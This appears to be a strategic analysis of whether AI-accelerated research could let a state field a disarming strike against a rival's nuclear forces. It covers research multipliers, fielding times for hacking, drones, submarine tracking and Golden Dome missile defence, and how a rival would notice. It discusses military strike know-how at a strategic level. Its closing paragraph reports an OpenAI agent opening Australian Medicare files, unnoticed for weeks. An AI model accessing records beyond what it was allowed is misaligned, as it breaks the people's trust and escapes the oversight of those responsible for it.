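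In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26 per cent for August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution, but the more important problem is that the index doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and did nothing to speed up the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the real speed-up could be larger. The index is compatible with the August report.

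METR's November estimate, that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, is also fairly close. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, the company would have progressed at about 1.2 times its historical rate without AI, so the multiplier from AI is about 1.7. METR's estimate was rough, so the true multiplier could be noticeably higher or lower.

Estimates of individual productivity are larger. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model gave a figure of about 4 times. Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of these gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear. People may overestimate how much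 a tool helps them, and more lines of code do not always mean more discoveries.

Amdahl's law explains some of the gap between individual and company-wide gains. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the limit at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the company handed more of the reviewing to AI systems, something else would become the limit, perhaps computing power.

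Tests of the models themselves have given mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models must rerun the code behind a published paper and reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had exhausted the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic cautions that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development.

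METR ran a test closer to real research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 per cent gain in speed. It then gave six AI models the already optimised program and up to $10,000 to spend on computing, and they made only small contributions.

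*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The paper notes that many observers think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit, the easiest improvements. If so, early gains from AI might overstate later ones, although better models should also be able to make harder improvements.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups along the way. The team has since moved its forecast earlier because of the 2026 measurements. The evidence roughly supports a company-wide multiplier below 2 in August and perhaps around 2 by November. At a multiplier of 2, a six-month lead is worth about a year of algorithmic progress.

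### From AI research to weapons research

Even a very large speed-up in AI research might not carry over to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that are useful elsewhere in the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could get rapidly better at improving AI while its usefulness elsewhere grew at the old rate, for example because good training data for other work was scarce. They admit that this division is a simplification, and that progress could spill over from easy-to-check tasks to hard-to-check ones. They were writing about the economy, but most weapons research is hard to check.

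In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) looked at the military side. All four worked at OpenAI, and they interviewed senior national-security figures. They think the case that AI will substantially advance science gets stronger by the day, but they found very few measurements of its effect so far and "no sound ability to project into the future". OpenAI benefits commercially when people expect a lot from AI, so this admission is more persuasive than it would be from a sceptic.

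Experts disagree about how AI will affect the pace of science. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if it makes better predictions from incorrect theories, because researchers would keep those theories for longer. Microsoft's chief executive says the company aims to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. Optimists also point to AI systems that predict the results of experiments better than people do, and to the prospect of automating the whole research cycle from hypothesis to evaluation. Sceptics point to basic weaknesses in the models, and to signs that science has become less productive as the number of papers has grown.

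Even Microsoft's ambition amounts to a multiplier of 10, and Forethought's figure is similar. Forethought estimates that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human effort, which grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Three years of 25-fold growth would multiply AI effort more than 15,000 times, yet Forethought expects the result to be a century of technological progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the usual pace. So the people who expect AI to transform technology in general have in mind speed-ups of about 10, while the multipliers of 250 and 2,000 in *AI 2027* apply only to AI algorithms. Much of the argument about a lead of months depends on applying one of these AI-algorithm multipliers to weapons.

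Pruet and colleagues consider what would happen if AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, its next generation of nuclear missile submarines. Before the last one sails, the science would be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on submarines, and it supports the obsolescence version of the claim. But the change takes ten years, and the example assumes the speed-up it illustrates.

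### Which fields need physical tests

Pruet and colleagues conclude from the history of deep learning that it tends to solve a problem when people can measure success and supply enough data and computing power. In AI research, a computer can measure success in minutes or days, whereas weapons researchers often have to build a weapon and test it.

| Field | What AI could do on computers | What still needs the physical world |
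|---|---|---|
| Hacking and codebreaking | Nearly everything, including tests on copies of the target | Checking that the copy matches the rival's real system |
| Finding launchers in images | Training and testing on archived pictures | New pictures, and trials against decoys and camouflage |
| Stealth coatings and other materials | Proposing and screening candidates | Making samples, measuring them and exposing them to weather |
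| Undersea sensing | Processing signals and simulating the ocean | Sea trials in different waters and seasons |
| Missile defence | Simulating flights and guidance | Flight tests against realistic targets |

Codebreaking resembles AI research most closely. Pruet and colleagues recall that the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, the method behind secure internet connections, and kept it secret for years. Its mathematicians needed no laboratory, and an AI system might make a similar discovery inside a data centre without anyone outside noticing.

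Undersea sensing is very different. AI systems have begun to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical outside the laboratory. But even after an AI system proposed the right material, someone would have to make and measure it, build a detector, and test at sea whether it can tell a submarine from the magnetic noise of waves and rocks. Conditions at sea change with the seasons, so a detector that has to work all year needs roughly a year of trials, however capable its designers are. The leader can run trials with its own submarines but not with its rival's.

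Missile defence has a similar problem. The United States has carried out about twenty intercept tests of its main homeland defence system since 1999, and the interceptor missed in nearly half of them. Each test takes months to prepare. AI might speed up preparation and would probably help researchers learn more from the results, but a target missile would still take about half an hour to cross an ocean.

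The best counterargument is that good simulations can replace tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its laboratories maintain the arsenal with computer models and smaller experiments. A much better scientist, human or AI, would presumably need fewer tests to learn the same thing. But the American models work because their designers can check them against more than a thousand earlier explosions, and the laboratories use them mostly for weapons close to tested designs. There is no comparable record of attempts to find every submarine in a hostile navy against which to check a simulation.

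### Putting a number on R

A simple version of Amdahl's law gives an estimate. Divide the research into thinking, which includes design, analysis and simulation, and physical testing, and apply a separate speed-up to each:

R = (thinking time ÷ its speed-up) + (testing time ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose that researchers without AI would need twenty years to find a way of tracking submarines that was good enough to disarm a rival, and that half of that time would go to thinking and half to testing. The table compares this project with a twenty-year project that is all thinking, such as some kinds of codebreaking.

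| Thinking goes faster by | Testing goes faster by | Half thinking, half testing | All thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | No speed-up | 15 years | 10 years |
| 10 times | No speed-up | 11 years | 2 years |
| 100 times | 2 times | About 5 years | Between 2 and 3 months |
| 100 times | 10 times | About 13 months | Between 2 and 3 months |

The twenty years is a guess, and so is the even split. If the project would take people only five years, perhaps because a secret programme is already well along, every entry in the table falls to a quarter. If some physical limit makes the ocean too noisy, no multiplier helps. But the table does show that the speed of testing matters most. Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further hardly shortens a project that is half testing, whereas a tenfold speed-up in testing removes most of the remaining time. Anyone arguing that R would be a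 matter of months for sensors or interceptors has to explain how the tests would speed up, and that explanation can't come from an argument about AI research.

Some of the speed-up might come from running tests in parallel. A rich country could send out twenty ships instead of two. This works when the tests are independent, but each test's design usually depends on the last one's results. Robots could make samples around the clock, but they would have to be built first.

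The table also leaves out the time AI itself takes to improve. R starts when the leader's research begins to accelerate, and in *AI 2027* the multiplier does not reach 100 until five to eight months after AI systems take over the coding. A software weapon that took another two or three months would then arrive in less than a year. Undersea sensing would take about a year and a half in total on the table's most generous row and more than five years on the row above it. If the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself and the multiplier stays near 2, then on these assumptions R is a decade or more even for codebreaking.

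These estimates include only the tests designers use to learn whether an idea works. Tests to convince a government that the finished weapon works count as fielding time, and a leader would probably want many of them before risking several cities on a new sensor.

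## How long it takes to turn a design into a working force

The fielding time, F, is how long it takes to turn a design that could help disarm a rival into a working force. It includes setting up factories, making the equipment, getting it into orbit or onto the seabed, training crews and running trials. Hacking skips most of these steps, but drones, satellites, undersea sensors and missile defences need nearly all of them.

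### What past programmes took

The United States took about seven years to field the first few interceptors of its main defence against long-range missiles, even with decades of earlier research to draw on. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, from the think tank CSIS, dates the programme office to April 1997 and the planned deployment to 2003. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* gives 2004 as the year the system began operating. It didn't have today's 44 interceptors until 2017. The table gives dates for other programmes that resemble the systems usually named as ways to carry out a disarming strike.

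| Means | Programme | Start | Force in place | Time | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges | About 2006 | Early 2010 | 3 to 4 years | Press investigations |
| Hidden drones | Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases | Late 2023 | June 2025 | 18 months | Ukrainian government |
| Mass drones | Ukraine's first million small attack drones in a year | December 2023 | End of 2024 | 1 year | Ukrainian government |
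| Satellites | Starlink's first 10,000 | May 2019 | October 2025 | Over 6 years | Launch records |
| Undersea sensing | The US Navy's seabed listening arrays | 1951 | About 1958 | About 7 years | Navy histories |
| Missile defence | Safeguard, a US system to protect missile silos | 1967 | 1975 | 8 years | Pimpale |
| Missile defence | Ground-based Midcourse Defense | 1997 | 2004 | 7 years | CSIS, Pimpale |

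These times mostly overstate F, because several programmes started before their designs were finished. The Starlink figure is the least affected, since SpaceX was already launching working satellites in 2019 and spent the next six years making and launching more of them.

Ukraine's small drones are the fastest case. Hundreds of workshops assembled them from cheap commercial parts, and an AI-assisted programme could probably do the same. The Pentagon's comparable effort, Replicator, was much slower. But most of these drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, too short a range to reach a missile base in Siberia. Ukraine's attack on Russia's bomber bases is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia in trucks and launched them near the airfields. By American estimates they destroyed about ten aircraft, all of them standing in the open. The preparations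 took a year and a half, probably spent mostly on moving people and trucks without getting caught, which a faster factory would not have sped up.

Tracking submarines would take several forces at once. In a shorter article, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) suggests using radar satellites to pick up the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and laser satellites that can see down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Both would give only occasional sightings, so he thinks underwater drones would have to follow the submarines continuously. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

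Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these plans on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy said that most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. If a drone could follow a submarine for two weeks and a patrol lasted ten weeks, the leader would need five drones in turn for every submarine, and each would have to make contact before the previous one left. He also expected that a network of millions of sensors would need some in contested waters, where the rival could sabotage them. The US Navy tracked many Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, but those submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. Even then, the Navy never tracked enough of them for a disarming strike.

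### Golden Dome's three years

Missile defence matters to the argument because it could stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered on 27 January 2025, is the best current evidence on how long such a defence would take to build. According to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), the order asked for an array of space-based interceptors that could hit missiles while their engines were still burning. The US Air Force started its first programme for such weapons in 1961, and no country has deployed one yet.

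The administration said it could build the shield in about three years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay arguing that AI will eventually undermine most countries' deterrents, calls this estimate optimistic and says even three years would give a rival plenty of time to respond.

The schedule now has two stages. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the first, due by 2028, is meant to deter an attempt to kill America's leaders or a limited attack by a rogue state, mostly with equipment the armed forces already own. The second, due in 2035, would add technology that isn't ready yet, such as directed-energy weapons. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be the existing ground-based system with a few additions, such as extra protection for Washington. So the three-year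 deadline now applies to a much smaller system, and the shield in the original order has become a ten-year project.

The existing system is a weak starting point. Each of its 44 interceptors has about a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to about 96 per cent, but the stock would cover only eleven warheads, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be about 63 per cent. A single surviving submarine could launch dozens of warheads. According to the Atlantic Council, the Biden administration planned to add only twenty interceptors, starting in 2028. Even the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength*, which favours missile defence, describes US protection against Chinese missiles in mid-flight as extremely limited.

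Twenty-one months after the order, officials were still settling how the new system would work. Since February 2026, a task force of about 100 people had been holding planning sessions with some 300 people from companies and government agencies. Its deputy commander told reporters that "there's a lot we still have to figure out" (Military Times, *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026).

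Funding is also a problem. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, estimates that it will cost $185 billion through 2035, and Congress had approved about $23 billion by April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully met the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, though Guetlein said the estimate did not reflect what he was building. In August he warned that the effort would probably end unless it got more funding, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*.

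A leader in a real emergency might find the money quickly, so some of this delay belongs under G, the government's own delay, rather than F. But engineering has caused trouble as well. In April 2026 the US Space Force hired twelve companies to develop prototype space-based interceptors. Interfax-Ukraine's *Pentagon drops SpaceX from Golden Dome interceptor project*, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX and several others have since left the competition because they failed its first stage, which tested components such as core software and engines. SpaceX still works on other parts of the shield, but its early exit suggests that even the best rocket company may find interceptors difficult.

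### Why one missile could need 1,600 interceptors

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes, and they fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute. During the engine burn, or boost phase, the missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. Williams and Dahlgren (2022), in *Boost-Phase Missile Defense*, give these reasons for attacking early, and note that even well-known critics of current missile defences have supported some version of boost-phase defence.

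The difficulty is getting an interceptor close enough in time. *Drone-based, Boost-Phase Intercept of North Korean ICBMs* finds that interceptors on drones off the North Korean coast could not protect the whole continental United States from the Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuelled missile. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, but each one circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment nearly all of them are somewhere else.

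*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says that the United States would need more than 1,600 space-based interceptors to destroy a single Hwasong-18 reliably. The figure probably comes from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). In the study's technical supplement, the society assumed that the Hwasong-18 burns for 170 seconds, compared with 289 seconds for the older, liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15.

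A rough calculation shows how strongly burn time affects the number of interceptors needed. Suppose detecting the launch and giving the order takes 50 seconds, and an interceptor then travels at 4 kilometres a second. It has 120 seconds before the Hwasong-18 burns out, so it can reach about 480 kilometres and cover a circle of roughly 720,000 square kilometres. The Earth's surface is about 700 times as large, so about 700 evenly spread interceptors would be needed to have one in range on average. Leaving no gaps would take many more, and real interceptors also need time to accelerate, so a total of 1,600 is plausible. Against the Hwasong-15, the same calculation gives about 180 instead of 700, because the longer burn doubles the distance an interceptor can cover.

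The physicists assessed American defences against one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, over the next 15 years. They judged that these defences would probably remain weak throughout that period, even without considering missiles with several warheads, manoeuvring warheads, or the Russian and Chinese arsenals. A missile with a shorter burn than the Hwasong-18 would take more interceptors to stop.

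A state that attempts a disarming strike needs a defence only against the few weapons that survive it, and Pimpale analyses this easier task. But the most likely survivor is a submarine, which can fire about one missile a minute from the same area of sea. Pimpale starts from 10,000 interceptors per missile, more than six times the essay's figure, and multiplies by ten for a salvo of ten missiles, which gives 100,000. Multiplying by ten probably overstates the number needed, and so understates his own case, because satellites move about 450 kilometres in a minute and fresh ones come into range between launches. A sensible estimate is still in the tens of thousands, and there are only about 10,000 Starlink satellites.

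### Pimpale's case that AI makes weapons cheap

Pimpale argues that nuclear deterrence has lasted because breaking it costs too much, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. But if AI did most of the leading country's engineering and paperwork, and the price of its interceptors fell to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leading country could afford to build more interceptors than the rival could build missiles.

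That example needs a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and make the two weapons equally expensive. The defender would still be worse off if it had to fire several interceptors at each warhead.

Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to estimate how much of the cost AI could remove. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and offices, lawyers and sales staff take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent pays for making and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require making and launching to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper.

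Pimpale thinks this is possible because the last category includes engineers who check quality, and because suppliers' prices include their own design work. A star tracker, an instrument that measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He expects larger savings on military products, which involve more paperwork and need staff with security clearances.

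The star tracker example is fair, but it also counts against his argument. Star trackers are expensive mainly because companies make so few of them. Anyone who ordered 100,000, including the rival, would pay much less for each, with or without advanced AI. The accounts of small rocket companies also overstate research's share of the cost of a mass-produced weapon, because a company that builds thousands of the same interceptor spreads its design costs over all of them. AI would save most on weapons that a country builds in small numbers, but a disarming strike needs many weapons.

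Physical work limits some of the savings he predicts. He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to $3 million. But each one sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, and he doubts AI would reduce that cost much. The combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, a little less than fourfold. Putting several interceptors in one silo would lower the cost per interceptor.

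Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in space might cost only $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. This assumes that each weighs a tonne and costs $100,000, and that launch costs fall from about $1,600 per kilogram to $100. At today's launch price, getting them into orbit would cost $160 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a network of space-based interceptors would cost more than $700 billion, though it priced a different design.

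Even if he is right about the money, somebody still has to launch 100,000 tonnes of equipment. SpaceX's Falcon 9 carries about 17 tonnes when the company recovers the booster, and it flew roughly 160 times in 2025. At that rate, launching it all would take more than 35 years. A rocket that carried 100 tonnes could do it in 1,000 flights, or nearly one a day for three years. Satellites in low orbits tend to last only about five years, so the leader would have to replace some 20,000 a year to maintain the network.

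Pimpale accepts most of this. He writes that launch rates and production lines would determine how long fielding takes, and that mass production depends on practical know-how that AI may not supply. He allows three to five years for construction, and estimates that a country would need two to five years to break out once its AI lead was large enough. He also thinks that defence against an intact arsenal would remain implausible. This is the most detailed public case for an AI-enabled disarming strike, and it supports the claim that deterrence may weaken in the 2030s much better than it supports the claim that a country could win within months.

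### Robot factories

The usual reply to estimates like these is that AI would speed up factory construction itself. Robots would build factories that make more robots, so output would accelerate as AI research would in an intelligence explosion. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion, and *AI 2027* broadly agrees with its account.

In the scenario, both governments set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI systems plan everything and most regulations don't apply. At first the AI systems direct human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the American zones make a million robots a month. Without outside trade, their output would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy shortens that time. The world economy doubles roughly every twenty years.

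The scenario's main evidence for a one-year doubling time is that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year, so it might be able to produce another factory's worth of machinery in the same time if raw materials didn't run out. The comparison is loose because machine tools are harder to make than car doors, and because a car factory assembles parts that other factories have made from steel, glass and chips. A robot economy would have to expand all of those suppliers too.

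The Second World War is a better comparison because it happened. American companies converted car factories to make aircraft and tanks, and *AI 2027* imagines a similar but faster conversion. American military aircraft production rose from roughly 6,000 in 1940 to more than 95,000 in 1944, which suggests that output of one kind of product can double every year for four years when a government takes workers and materials from everything else. But Ford's Willow Run plant, the most famous example, broke ground in 1941 to build a bomber that had first flown in 1939, and it reached its goal of one bomber an hour only in 1944.

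A simple model shows how F depends on the doubling time. Suppose the leader's present industry would need 16 years to build everything a disarming strike requires. The leader first uses all its capacity to build more factories, then switches all of it to weapons at the best moment.

| Time for capacity to double | Time spent on factories | Time spent on weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | None | 16 years | 16 years |
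| 1 year | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 months | 15 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 6 weeks | Less than 9 months |

Robot factories would shorten F a great deal, but they would bring it down to months only if capacity doubled every month or so. *AI 2027* suggests that robots might eventually manage this, since some plants and insects double in weeks, but it treats that as a later stage and uses a doubling time of about a year for the period of the arms race. The model also favours the leader by assuming that every factory can switch to any weapon at once and that mines and power stations keep up.

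### Routes with little to build

Hacking needs almost no construction. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks it is also the field where advanced AI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. But in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he doubts that such hacking could leave an enemy defenceless. Cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities. He also sees no reliable way for an AI to cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks.

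An air gap is a serious obstacle but not a complete barrier. Stuxnet crossed one at Iran's enrichment plant, where somebody seems to have carried it in on a memory stick, and it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. But the attackers needed years and human helpers, and most of the plant's centrifuges survived.

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that the models were quickly getting better at carrying out long hacking tasks on their own, including attacks on simulated networks. These evaluations are good evidence that attackers will need less time and skill to break into ordinary systems. They are much weaker evidence about nuclear command systems, whose designs are secret and whose owners isolate them and watch them closely. They also don't test whether an attacker could disable many separate systems at once. American nuclear command alone uses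 more than 150 systems, according to Lalwani. Pimpale himself thinks attackers are unlikely to succeed in hacking launch-on-warning systems outright, although they might delay or confuse them.

The other quick route is better analysis of data a country already has. Winter-Levy said the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. It also has many pictures of Chinese missile launchers, some from parades in Beijing. An AI system trained on this material could shrink the area an attacker has to search for each launcher. Nobody would have to build anything except perhaps more computers, so F might be only weeks or months. But software can't find a launcher that no sensor recorded, and existing satellites may not pass over often enough to follow a truck-mounted launcher that moves at night.

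Pimpale thinks an attacker could get by with building even less if it struck without warning in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and the attacker would already own most of the weapons it needed. It would still have to find the few enemy submarines at sea and stop any missiles that survived the strike. In the table of past programmes, systems for those two tasks took the longest to field.

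Weisiger raises two more problems, which matter more in a long war than in a single strike. Opponents find defences against new weapons, as in Ukraine, where both sides use jammers and nets against drones. Advanced armies at war also destroy each other's equipment so quickly that the rate of resupply limits what any AI could do with it. A leader planning a single surprise attack might not need to replace anything afterwards, but it would have to keep its ocean drones and satellites working for months or years while it waited for every part of the force to be ready.

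### Why an attacker needs tests

However quickly a weapon is designed, only testing can show how often it works. A disarming strike needs very high reliability, because even a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers leaves retaliation very likely. As a rough rule, after a run of tests with no failures, an observer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below three divided by the number of tests. Showing 90 per cent reliability therefore takes about 30 successes in a row, 99 per cent takes about 300, and 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000.

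Engineers need fewer tests of the whole system if they test components separately and use simulations, and AI should help with both. But faster design creates a problem, because each major redesign makes some earlier test results irrelevant. A company that improves its interceptor every week may end up with an excellent design that has had little flight testing.

Skipping tests can leave a military with weapons that fail in combat. The US Navy entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which it had hardly tested with live warheads. The torpedoes ran too deep, and many exploded too early or not at all. The Navy took nearly two years of war to find and fix the faults, but it could learn from each failed attack, whereas a country that attempted a disarming strike would not get a second try.

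Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this problem affects every part of such a strike, including hacking. An attacker can't test its tools on the real command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. It would have to use a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the original. Stuxnet's developers reportedly tested it on centrifuges that Libya had given up, which were the same type as Iran's, but an attacker is unlikely to be able to get a spare nuclear command system.

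Lalwani suggested imagining an official who tells the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons. The president would have to decide whether to believe it. Weisiger sees reason for doubt because current AI systems solve hard problems and then make elementary mistakes, and he expects new military ones to have blind spots. Winter-Levy added that testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic changes usually take much longer than the technical breakthrough, and he expected this to remain true even if AI improved very suddenly.

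A leader could accept less certainty. Some American strategists believe in limiting damage. They think losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, and that weapons able to make that difference are worth having. A government that thought this way, or feared something worse if it waited, might attack after 30 tests instead of 3,000. This would shorten F, but only because the leader was willing to lose more.

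### Estimates of F

The estimates below are based on the past programmes, Pimpale's construction times and the model of factory growth. In the third column, the three to five years for missile defence is Pimpale's estimate. The other figures in that column are judgements based on the assumption that AI and robots help a great deal.

| Means | Past programmes | F with a great deal of help | What would still take time |
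|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Little after the tools work | Days to weeks | Checking that the tools fit the real network |
| Better analysis of existing data | No close precedent | Weeks to months | Comparing its answers with known locations |
| Drones near the launchers | 1 to 2 years | 6 to 12 months | Getting them into place without discovery |
| Radar satellites | Over 6 years for thousands | 1 to 3 years | Launches |
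| Undersea tracking | About 7 years | 2 to 4 years | Laying sensors and trials in every season |
| Missile defence | 7 to 10 years | 3 to 5 years | Launches, silos and interception tests |

The figure for hacking is low because it leaves out the work of getting into the network, which is counted as research and may take years by itself. The figures for undersea tracking and missile defence would fall if the leader had begun building secretly before its AI research accelerated, and rise if it insisted on 99.9 per cent reliability. Once the design was finished, a leader that needed only to blind its rival for an hour could be ready in weeks, but one that also had to find every submarine would probably need at least two years.

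## How quickly a rival could notice and respond

A leader that had to find every enemy submarine would need at least two years to field its equipment after finishing the design. What the rival could do in that time depends on how long its government takes to notice and understand the danger (N), to decide (D), and to act (A). History gives reasonable estimates of D and A, but N is harder to estimate because AI research may leave few outward signs.

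### What outsiders can see

A large AI project is hard to hide in its early stages. The most advanced models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and satellites can photograph the sites while builders are still clearing the ground. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a much-debated paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that burying such a data centre would add years to its construction. A government that watches for these sites starts with N at zero or below, because it knows about the buildings before the research inside them accelerates.

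A rival can't tell from orbit what a data centre's computers are doing, because a centre that answers customers' questions looks much like one that designs submarine sensors. Weapons research used to need thousands of people, large budgets and long schedules. Pruet and colleagues note that this gave rivals some view of one another's progress, which helped to keep relations stable. They think an AI system in a small data centre could make a discovery that outsiders would have essentially no way of seeing.

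Most discoveries still have to leave the data centre before they can threaten anybody. The times below are rough judgements.

| What the leader does | What a rival could see | When the rival would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Builds data centres | Construction, power lines, waste heat | A year or more before they open |
| Speeds up its AI research | New models, spies' reports, similar progress in the rival's own laboratories | Weeks to months |
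| Discovers a way to track submarines | Possibly nothing | During sea trials, or later |
| Launches satellites and lays seabed sensors | Every launch, and ships working in odd places | Hours for a launch, months for its purpose |
| Breaks into military networks | Possibly nothing | Perhaps only during the attack |

Secret research therefore gives the leader less surprise if the weapon is something large. If undersea tracking takes two to four years to field, and the rival works out what the new equipment is for after six months of launches, the rival still has 18 to 42 months left, even if it learned nothing about the research. The leader could delay this recognition by presenting the satellites as a project to map sea ice. But hacking and better analysis of existing images need no construction, so a rival might get no warning of them.

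### Seeing the evidence and believing it

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb on 29 August 1949. American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust within days. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly was over, and colleagues had to show them more evidence. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened. The government had been much worse at predicting the bomb. That summer, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date.

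Soviet spies reported on the Manhattan Project during the war, and Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it in July 1945. The project employed more than 100,000 people. An AI project might have only a few hundred who understood the important results, but that would still give a foreign intelligence service plenty of targets.

The first superintelligence will not release radioactive dust that aircraft can collect, as a nuclear test can. The Modern War Institute expects governments to recognise such a system gradually, with much argument over whether it counts. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explains that the usual indicators may mislead them, because intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more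 efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Research is also spread over many laboratories, and a government might put out false information to make its own programme look backward.

Arnold also worries about false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Something similar happened after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. American politicians noticed the launch at once but misjudged what it meant, and they warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour for several years, until satellite photographs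 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

Leaders may also have the information and not act as if it were true. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that officials had a "visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sees the same danger in China. He writes that a larger share of influential people there than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could follow American research closely and still be unprepared. Delaney nonetheless thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a United States with superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, because he expects China to understand the stakes much better as AI becomes more capable and its effects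 clearer.

Arnold also thinks that China can track American AI progress more easily than the United States can track China's. American companies have weak security, and an open society makes spying simpler, whereas Chinese AI companies work closely with a state that watches its own citizens. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, which helps the Americans. Most versions of the military argument have the United States in the lead, so China would be the one that needs to notice, and it is better placed to do so.

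### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, between 10 and 15 weeks later. This is a real case of a government finding out late that an AI system had opened government records.

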